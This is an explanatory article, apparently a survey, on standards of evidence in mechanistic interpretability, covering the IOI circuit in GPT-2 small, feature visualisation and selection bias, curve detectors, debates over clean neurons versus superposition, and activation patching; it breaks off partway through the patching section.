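# Standards of evidence and presentation in mechanistic interpretability

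## What a claim about a model's mechanism says

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining how it works inside. Developers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes the procedure it ends up using, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. A mechanistic claim is a statement about which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what those parts compute. Researchers support such claims with pictures, experiments, numerical scores and occasionally proofs, and they disagree about how much each kind of evidence can support. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect.

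### The parts of a language model

Researchers usually study transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes while processing a particular text are its activations. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from that total and adds its output to it. Because the outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove or replace one contribution and see how the model's final output changes.

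Layers contain two main kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a mix of the information from those positions, weighted accordingly. A head "attends to" a token when the weight on it is large. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it.

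Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This makes them harder to explain than a neuron that responded only to the colour blue. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (a particular pattern across many neurons). According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Barez and colleagues point out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

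A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network commonly used to separate overlapping features. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list with only a few entries active at once, then rebuilds the original list from the longer one. Researchers treat each entry of the longer list as a candidate feature. A circuit is a set of components and connections proposed to carry out one behaviour. The components can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or individual features.

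### The IOI circuit

One of the most closely studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They built their test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

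The main measure is the logit difference, which is the gap between the raw scores (logits) that a model gives to two possible next tokens. If "Mary" gets 17.0 and "John" gets 13.5, the logit difference is 3.5. Probability grows with the exponential of the logit, so "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely as "John". If an experimenter ablates a head (removes its contribution) and the difference drops to 1.0, the ratio falls to about 2.7. At zero the two names are equally likely, and below zero "John" is more likely.

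Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, with the right name scoring higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. These figures compare only the two names, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports that the model's accuracy is 79.7%, presumably because the right name has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

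Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm. It finds all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs more than once, and outputs what is left. Each step has its group of heads:

- **Duplicate token heads** work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and pass on the position of the repeated name.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) work at the end of the sentence. They pick up that information and turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John".
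- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Four more groups complete the circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition in another way. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, which Wang and colleagues guess may limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Backup name mover heads do little until someone ablates the name movers, and then take over their function.

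### Claims of rising strength

The statement "This is how GPT-2 small does it" combines several claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scale, which runs from associations (A tends to occur with B) through interventions (changing A changes B) to counterfactuals (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B).

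Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict refusals from the model's activations, the activations contain information about refusal. If altering the activations causes refusals, this shows an effect only on the prompts tried. Neither result establishes that someone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

A finer division helps for circuits. In the table, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of the name mover heads.

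| Claim | In the IOI case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A component matters | Head 9.9 raises the logit difference | Replacing its output changes the logit difference no more than replacing a random head's output |
| It has a certain role | Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to | It attends to a name and promotes some other token |
| A set of components suffices | The 26 heads do the task without the other heads | The logit difference collapses once the other heads are ablated |
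| The set carries out this algorithm | The heads find names, drop repeated ones and output the rest | The model succeeds where the algorithm gives no answer, or the intermediate steps do not occur |
| No other account fits | Only this circuit and this algorithm explain the behaviour | A different circuit or algorithm passes the same tests |
| The account holds elsewhere | It covers other sentences and other models | New sentences or models rely on different heads, or on the same heads in different roles |

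Even a claim that a component matters has to state the conditions under which it holds. The three name mover heads are at the centre of the circuit, and they contribute directly to the output while the rest of the model is intact. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Judged by that result alone, the name mover heads would seem not to matter.

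The evidence for the role labels is uneven, but it is good for the name mover heads. The more strongly they attend to a name, the more they raise that name's score (a correlation above 0.81). When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, the name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

"Interpretability in the Wild" separates two signals from the S-inhibition heads, one for which name is repeated and one for where it appears. Reversing only the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name signal left it at 1.77. Most of the heads' effect therefore comes from the position signal, a detail that the three-step summary leaves out.

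There is less evidence for the role of the duplicate token heads. Wang and colleagues checked that these heads attend to repeated tokens in random text, and they list further checks that they skipped for lack of time. Earlier research had labeled the induction heads as heads that continue repeated sequences. In this circuit their output serves as a pointer to a position, so the old label would have described their role poorly.

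The 26 heads suffice only in combination with MLP layers. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but they left every MLP layer running, and the model cannot do the task at all when all the MLP layers after the first are removed. Joshi and colleagues stress that sufficiency also doesn't make the set necessary, since another route through the model may do equally well.

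The algorithm has a more serious problem when "Mary was happy" is inserted in the middle of the text. Both names then occur twice, so removing every repeated name leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of such sentences, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra "John" caused no comparable increase. They presented this as a use of their knowledge of the circuit, but conceded that they did not fully understand what the model does with such sentences.

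Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, emphasized that the model still succeeds. In their version, the logit difference was still 2.12, which gives the right name a probability of about 89% if only the two names compete. Both readings are possible because the algorithm doesn't specify an output for this case, so nobody could say beforehand how large a drop would confirm it. The three steps are wrong as a full description of what GPT-2 small does, but they may still describe one influence among several.

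Nainani and colleagues also found that the circuit alone had a logit difference of 2.72 on these sentences, higher than the full model's. They traced this to the ablation, which removes every input to the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John". With only that input left, the circuit is almost certain to rule out "John", whatever the full model does.

No one has ruled out all other accounts. Wang and colleagues report that a smaller set of heads, without the backup and negative name movers, reproduces the behaviour about as well, although it fails some of their other tests more easily. *Position* (2026) proposes that authors disclose the assumptions on which their causal claims depend.

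The list of heads has held up better on new inputs than the algorithm has. When Nainani and colleagues searched again for circuits on sentences with two or three mentions of "Mary", they recovered all the original heads, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections. Results from other models are less encouraging. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these did not attend to the two names.

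The same question applies to claims about features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a "refusal" feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

### Leavitt and Morcos on falsifiability

The demand that mechanistic claims be falsifiable predates the IOI circuit. A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on methods that build intuition from individual examples, and that this had already led to illusory progress in some cases. A striking picture often comes without a falsifiable claim, yet it makes viewers feel they understand the network whether or not the network works the way the picture suggests.

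They wrote of the "seductive allure of visualization" and used two popular methods as case studies. One was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that supposedly drove the network's decision. Some saliency methods turned out to be insensitive to the network's parameters. A map that hardly depends on what the network has learned cannot explain the network's decision, even though the highlighted region often looks sensible to a person.

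The other case was the study of single neurons. A neuron's response to one kind of image is not by itself evidence that the network relies on that neuron to recognise such images, though labelling the neuron after them can suggest that it does. To find out, someone has to interfere with the neuron and see whether recognition gets worse.

Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition as a source of hypotheses that experiments could test, and they graded example hypotheses from very weak to strong. In the IOI case, "head 9.9 has something to do with names" is weak because almost any result would fit it. "Replacing head 9.9's output with its output on a sentence about three other people will lower the logit difference" is stronger because a single experiment could refute it. Wang and colleagues went from intuition to testing in roughly this way when they studied the name mover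 heads. They looked at attention patterns, guessed that the heads copy names, and then measured the copying.

Lee and colleagues judge that causal work of this type comes closer to the standard than heatmaps do, and that its hypotheses are weakly to moderately falsifiable. They still object that intervening on one feature often changes several behaviours, or works on one input and fails on a similar one, and that different features can appear to drive the same behaviour. Unless researchers say in advance which of these outcomes would count as failure, they can interpret any of them as consistent with their hypothesis.

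### Where such claims appear

Venues that publish mechanistic claims differ widely in how they check them. Distill, a web journal with interactive diagrams, ran from 2016 to 2021. Its referees reviewed each article through the issue tracker of the article's GitHub repository, where anyone could follow their exchanges with the authors (Distill (2018)). When the journal went on hiatus, its volunteer editors explained that they had struggled with burnout and had come to doubt whether running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to publish their own work.

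Self-publication is now common. The AI company Anthropic publishes long illustrated articles on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, some with comments from outside researchers. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, people post work without formal refereeing and readers criticize it in the comments. The preprint server arXiv screens submissions but does not referee them. Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR use referees, who usually read the paper without rerunning the experiments. Workshops at these conferences, including the one where Leavitt and Morcos presented their critique, usually have a lighter review process.

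Barez and colleagues colour-code the citations in their survey by whether the work has passed formal peer review, and warn against treating unreviewed work as automatically worse. The same work can also fall into both categories. *Interpretability in the Wild* was a preprint and a NeurIPS workshop paper in 2022, then an ICLR conference paper in 2023. The abstract on the ICLR site lists 28 heads in the circuit, while the preprint lists 26.

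## Pictures, top examples and the danger of selection

Much of the early evidence in mechanistic interpretability consisted of pictures. To learn what a neuron did, researchers made an image that strongly activated it, or collected the photographs that activated it most, and described what they saw. Many of the neurons studied this way were in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. People who study language models still often start with pictures or lists of examples.

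### What the pictures show

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image designed to activate one neuron. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to increase it, and repeats this many times. Without constraints, this tends to produce static that people can't interpret, so researchers add penalties and small random shifts that favour more natural images. The picture therefore depends on these settings as well as on the neuron.

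To find a neuron's top-activating examples, a researcher runs a dataset through the network, ranks the inputs by how strongly they excite the neuron, and displays the first ten or twenty. Because these are real inputs, they show how the neuron responds to things that occur naturally, but they can't separate what excites the neuron from whatever tends to appear with it. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) mention in *Curve Detectors* that many of the images that most excite one InceptionV1 neuron are of clocks. Someone who saw only those images might conclude that the neuron detects clocks, when it detects curves.

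Neither method shows what a neuron does to the rest of the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that excite this neuron doesn't mention "John".

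An attention plot is a grid that shows how much weight an attention head gives to each token when it processes each position. For a name mover head in the IOI task, the plot has a bright square in the row for the last position and the column for "Mary". This shows where the head takes information from, but not what information it takes or whether later parts of the model use it, so Wang and colleagues also measured whether the head copies the name.

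A weight diagram shows the connection between two neurons. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies each neuron at every position in the image, so a connection is a small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5. The earlier neuron excites the later one from positions with positive weights and inhibits it from positions with negative weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed that the positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one are arranged in a curve.

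Weight diagrams don't depend on a choice of images, but they mean little without labels for the two neurons, and those labels usually come from the other kinds of picture. The weights in *Zoom In* were also processed. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into and out of that step together, which ignores a nonlinear operation in between.

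### Choosing from thousands

A network has far more neurons, connections and attention plots than anyone can show. Layer 3b of InceptionV1, an early layer, has 480 neurons. The layer before it has 256, so there are 122,880 connections between the two that someone could draw. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but each produces a new plot for every sentence.

Suppose a head with no relevant role has a 1% chance of showing a sensible-looking pattern on a given sentence. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 144 such heads does so is 1 − 0.99^144, or about 76%. A reader who sees only that head's plot can't tell it from a real finding. A statistician would correct for the search by requiring each head to pass a test that an irrelevant head passes only about 0.035% of the time (5% divided by 144), which keeps the chance of any false find below 5%.

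Pictures rarely come with probabilities, so authors usually can't apply this correction to them directly. They can say how many candidates they looked at and how they chose among them. They can also run the same search on an untrained network. This check is worthwhile because sparse autoencoders can produce convincing features even from untrained networks.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made this complaint about *Zoom In*. He wrote that Olah and colleagues had picked a handful of circuits out of the many possible subnetworks and presented them as coherent mechanisms without correcting for testing many hypotheses. Casper thought the curve circuit was a great hypothesis, but he objected to choosing neurons and weights that seem to fit together and then building a story around them, since explanations found this way had failed to generalise in other cases. He considered this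 an unacceptable standard for work that people promote as a way to keep others safe.

Casper also compared the attractive cover picture of an earlier article on feature visualisation with typical visualisations from a deep layer of a later Inception model, which were much harder to describe. He worried that if everyone shows their best cases, the field will favour methods that do well in the best case and poorly on average. Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that real example images were more helpful than feature visualisations when people tried to predict how neurons would respond. One reader objected that visualisations can reveal which aspect of the example images a neuron responds to. Casper accepted that they can usefully supplement examples, but still wanted more rigorous tests and less reliance on intuition.

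How much selection weakens the evidence depends on the claim. A researcher can select a neuron and still show that it detects curves, provided they then test it with evidence that played no part in choosing it. Selection is a much bigger problem for claims about neurons in general. *Zoom In* also makes a claim of this kind. Olah and colleagues wrote that, after thousands of hours of studying neurons, they believed the typical neuron (or sometimes another direction in the activations) was understandable. A few good examples can't establish that, though the paper does call its main claims speculative.

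### The BERT illusion

Even an honest list of top examples can mislead, because it depends on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. They often found a clear theme within one dataset, but in another dataset the same neuron's top sentences could have a different, equally clear theme.

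They called this an interpretability illusion. Each theme was real, and no one had cherry-picked sentences from the list to produce it. The mistake was to treat the theme as the neuron's meaning when it described only the top-ranked sentences from one dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrowness of common datasets, each of which covers a small part of English. Suppose one dataset contains questions from a website and another contains sentences from novels. The questions that activate a neuron most might all be about travel, while the sentences that activate it most might all describe arguments. Neither list is likely to reveal what the neuron computes.

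The illusion also affected combinations of neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't avoid it. Shone and Dunlap list these shifting explanations among the observations that led researchers to give up on neurons. One can also draw the narrower lesson that researchers should check a label on a second dataset before publishing it.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The best-supported claim in *Zoom In* is that a family of neurons in layer 3b detects curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for it.

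| Argument | What Olah and colleagues did | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimised images to excite the neurons, and reliably got curves | A causal link, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation |
| Dataset examples | Looked at ImageNet images that excite the neurons strongly or moderately | Evidence from natural images, and a chance to notice a second kind of trigger |
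| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | Separation of curves from things that accompany them in photographs, such as clock faces |
| Joint tuning | Rotated natural images until one neuron stopped firing and the next one started | Evidence that the neurons detect the same shape at different angles |
| Feature implementation | Read the weights that lead into the neurons | An account of how the neurons compute their response, with no sign of a second cause |
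| Feature use | Looked at which later neurons receive the output | Evidence that the network uses the output as information about curves, for example to detect circles and spirals |
| Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights by hand and got neurons that behave much like the originals | Evidence that the explanation is detailed enough to rebuild the mechanism |

The usual pictures are feature visualisations and dataset examples, which someone could have selected to fit the claim. The other arguments are harder to support through selection because each involves a prediction that could have failed. For instance, if the neurons had been detecting clocks, plain drawings of curves should not have activated them.

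*Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, tested this at length. Simple drawings of curves excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image. Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles, to check whether the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation. The angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them into curves. The tests also revealed a weakness, in that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

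Olah and colleagues acknowledged that many of the smaller weights had no explanation and that the neurons might occasionally fire for something else. They claimed only that any other trigger must be rare or weak. Despite his criticism, Casper judged that the curve work left little room for plausible doubt. Curves are also a favourable case, since anyone can draw one and vary it systematically. *Zoom In* acknowledges that several of these methods become laborious for a neuron that detects something like dogs' heads from any angle.

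### The car-and-dog circuit

*Zoom In* provided much less evidence for superposition, which it illustrated with a single circuit. A car-detecting neuron in layer 4c of InceptionV1 receives input from wheel detectors in the lower part of its field of view and from car-window detectors in the upper part. It has strong connections to several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another dedicated car neuron.

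Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in neurons that mostly did something else, which would free a neuron for other uses. Since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, the two features would rarely interfere. Suppose a dog excites one or two of three dog neurons, while a car excites all three. A later neuron that fires only when all three are active could then detect the car.

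The weights alone are not enough to support this reading. They show that the car neuron excites the neurons in the next layer, but calling those dog neurons was a judgement based on pictures. If the network is storing the car feature for later use, some later neuron also has to recover it from the combination. Without such a neuron, the circuit shows only that cars and dogs excite some of the same neurons.

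In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people who had found the circuit, called this interpretation an error in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He writes that nothing later in the network reads the combination, so the car feature was not hidden. He also writes that the circuit was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw", and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

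*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao 高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes the new experiments, in which Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and ablate parts of it. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. The car signal passes through these neurons and continues to later circuits for classifying both cars and dogs.

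Gao also explains how the mistake arose. ImageNet contains many more pictures of dogs than of cars. When researchers optimised an image to excite one of these neurons, the process tended to drift towards dogs and stay there. Anyone who labelled such a neuron from its feature visualisation would have called it a dog neuron.

The new interpretation has better support than the old one because it rests on ablations as well as pictures and explains the misleading visualisations. But "front-facing and symmetrical" is also a role label. If it is correct, a dog in profile should excite these neurons much less than a dog facing the camera, and a symmetrical object that is neither a dog nor a car should excite them. The strength of the claim that nothing reads the combination depends on how thorough the search for such a reader was.

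*Zoom In* had another famous example, neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these have something in common, writing that the visualisations showed eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Cammarata now thinks they do share a feature, a V shape.

Gao says his team adjusted the visualisation method to stay closer to the way real images excite the neuron, and also looked at what inhibits it. Foxes' pointed faces and V-shaped jets of water excite it, while balls, wheels and round faces inhibit it. Casper had warned in 2023 that the published pictures didn't provide a complete understanding of this neuron, although he too thought it was a great hypothesis that the neuron had several unrelated triggers.

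Cammarata has drawn opposite conclusions about one neuron from two sets of pictures that differ largely in their settings. Drawing the shape, as *Curve Detectors* did, would show which conclusion is right. The new reading is right if plain V shapes excite the neuron strongly and cat faces and car fronts without a V do not. It should also explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

Losing the car-and-dog circuit doesn't refute superposition. Researchers have other evidence for it, including experiments on small artificial networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same model and split some of its polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Cammarata objects to this kind of evidence as well. Gao reports that Cammarata found that sparse autoencoder features can respond to a wider range of things than the original neurons do.

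### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

Besides correcting two examples, Cammarata's essay argues that neurons in general are understandable, and that researchers can study them directly, without a sparse autoencoder. His main evidence comes from retrained versions of InceptionV1 and from language models.

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and to design problems that later architectures fixed. When he trained improved versions with the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions represented broader categories, not combinations of unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large version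 had several.

Gao describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Under the superposition hypothesis, these ten neurons should have responded to a jumble of features, but Cammarata found all ten interpretable. One detected curves and rings, which ten separate curve detectors had covered before.

These experiments are good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to arbitrary mixtures. They are weaker evidence about the neurons of the original InceptionV1, because a network with a different architecture learns different neurons. Cammarata addresses this by retraining the original design, which still has messy late layers, and following the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they had expanded to respond to related things. Choosing the worst cases is much better than choosing the best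 ones, although he still decided for himself what counted as related.

Gao calls this pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron acquires new triggers that resemble its old ones, then further triggers that resemble those. One language-model neuron first detected the sound "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sound. He illustrates the idea with a neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

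With enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two things, so if every chain counts as one job, no neuron could be polysemantic. The idea becomes testable if it predicts the order of events during training. For example, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

For language models, he relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit's unit is the neuron pole, which is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

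Part of that difference comes from better tools, but part may come from the definition of success. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. By OpenAI's measure, only 5,203 of these explanations captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. A neuron can have one main function by Cammarata's standard and still fail that test if its weaker activations follow some other pattern.

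Cammarata acknowledges that his figure depends on how far down into the weak activations one looks, and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. He mentions a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. He puts the share of non-arbitrary neurons nearer 97% for some sets that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, but these were small samples. He removed the overall score from a draft, then restored it because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

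The essay describes itself as informal and a working hypothesis, and calls the audits preliminary. By the standard Casper applied to *Zoom In*, the 90% figure improves on a few attractive examples because it is at least a proportion. But it is still an estimate by a researcher with a thesis to defend, and nobody could reproduce it without fixed rules for what counts as one job.

### Replies and further tests

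The essay attracted a lot of attention, including from businesses. OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, about an acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays two other researchers' criticisms from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

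Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because someone might name the main function of 90% of the neurons in a model and still know very little about how they combine to produce a paragraph or solve an equation.

A different response is that clean neurons are compatible with superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models use superposition in the residual stream, where they need the space more. If features also overlapped in the MLP neurons, the interference would create too much noise. If this is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers would still need other tools for the residual stream.

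Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, and the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%. They report that most neurons have either a single mode of operation or one that far outweighs the others.

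They also had AI agents describe each neuron they tested, then checked whether the description could predict the neuron's behaviour. Given a description, another model could tell passages that excite the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and could write text that excited the neuron more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These tests are better than asking whether a description looks right, because a wrong description would usually fail them.

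But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any random passage will be obviously irrelevant, and a passage about Utah would be a harder test. The 95% also means less in ordinary text, where most passages don't excite a given neuron. Suppose one passage in a thousand excites it, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that do and 5% of those that don't. For every passage it correctly picks out, it would wrongly pick out about fifty others.

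The conclusions of *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* are more modest than its title. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and they base their case on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, where neurons have most of their influence. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, provide some independent support, having found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still do different things on different occasions, as the "John" neuron seems to.

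The sparsity result came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

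The number of neurons needed rose with model size. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but it has about 36 times as many, so it needed about 286,000 for each token, compared with 14,000. The number rose about sixfold in the Qwen3 family and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. Someone who wants to explain a single prediction by listing the neurons involved therefore has a longer list to read in a larger model, whether the percentage rises or falls.

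inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's percentage depends on what one counts. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With its neurons included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

This test measures sparsity, so it doesn't test Cammarata's 90% figure. A model could use few neurons at a time even if each had five unrelated functions, or use many neurons that each had only one. inneratom-ai say they are planning a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

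### Better samples

*Curve Detectors* shows how researchers can study a neuron without relying on the images that excite it most. Cammarata divided one curve neuron's activations into bins, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and took a random sample of images from each. He then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron, into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve and curves facing a different way.

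His labels matched the activations well. Strong activations went with clear curves, weaker ones with imperfect curves, and the most negative ones with curves at the wrong angle. One weakness was that he knew what the neuron was supposed to detect. He also began to see afterimages of curves after hundreds of images. A labeller who doesn't know the hypothesis would be better, and two would be better still because they could measure how often they disagree.

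Sampling the whole range matters because strong activations are rare. This neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, as a rough measure of its influence on the network. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, partly because visualising what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves in many of the unlabelled images. These visualisations are weaker evidence than the blind labels, because they are built from earlier neurons that mostly detect lines and curves themselves.

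A full account also has to count misses, which are curves the neuron doesn't respond to. Top examples can't reveal these. Cammarata and colleagues chose not to report a figure for misses, and a hypothetical example shows why measuring them is difficult. Suppose that out of a million image patches, 1,000 excite the neuron strongly, and 950 of those contain curves. If the labeller marks 1% of the remaining 999,000 as curves, there are 9,990 apparent misses and the neuron seems to detect only about 9% of all curves, but every one of those misses could be a labelling error. Drawn curves avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what is in each picture.

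Looking for what a whole family of neurons misses can also lead to discoveries. Cammarata and colleagues plotted the angles that the curve detectors in layer 3b cover and found gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill those gaps.

The same methods would suit language models. A researcher could draw neurons at random, write the descriptions from one set of texts and test them on another, and include passages that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive. The choice of texts needs as much care as the choice of neurons, as the BERT illusion showed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks Goodfire which prompts and documents its results came from, and proposes trying the methods on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts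 to get around the model's safety training.

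## Switching parts off and swapping activations

Pictures show what a component responds to, but not how the model uses that response. To find out, researchers change the component's activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* relied on such experiments throughout, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes them as the backbone of the field. The results depend on several choices that are easy to overlook.

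### One prompt and its twin

Suppose a researcher wants to ablate head 9.9, a name mover head in GPT-2 small, on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researcher runs the model up to layer 9, replaces the head's output with a substitute and lets the later layers run as usual. The effect of the ablation is the drop in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

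Activation patching takes the substitute from a run on a second prompt, which differs from the first in a chosen respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer became "John". Researchers call the original prompt clean and its twin corrupted, although here both are ordinary English. The procedure has three runs:

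1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

The patching effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the copied activation closes. With LD for the logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John":

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

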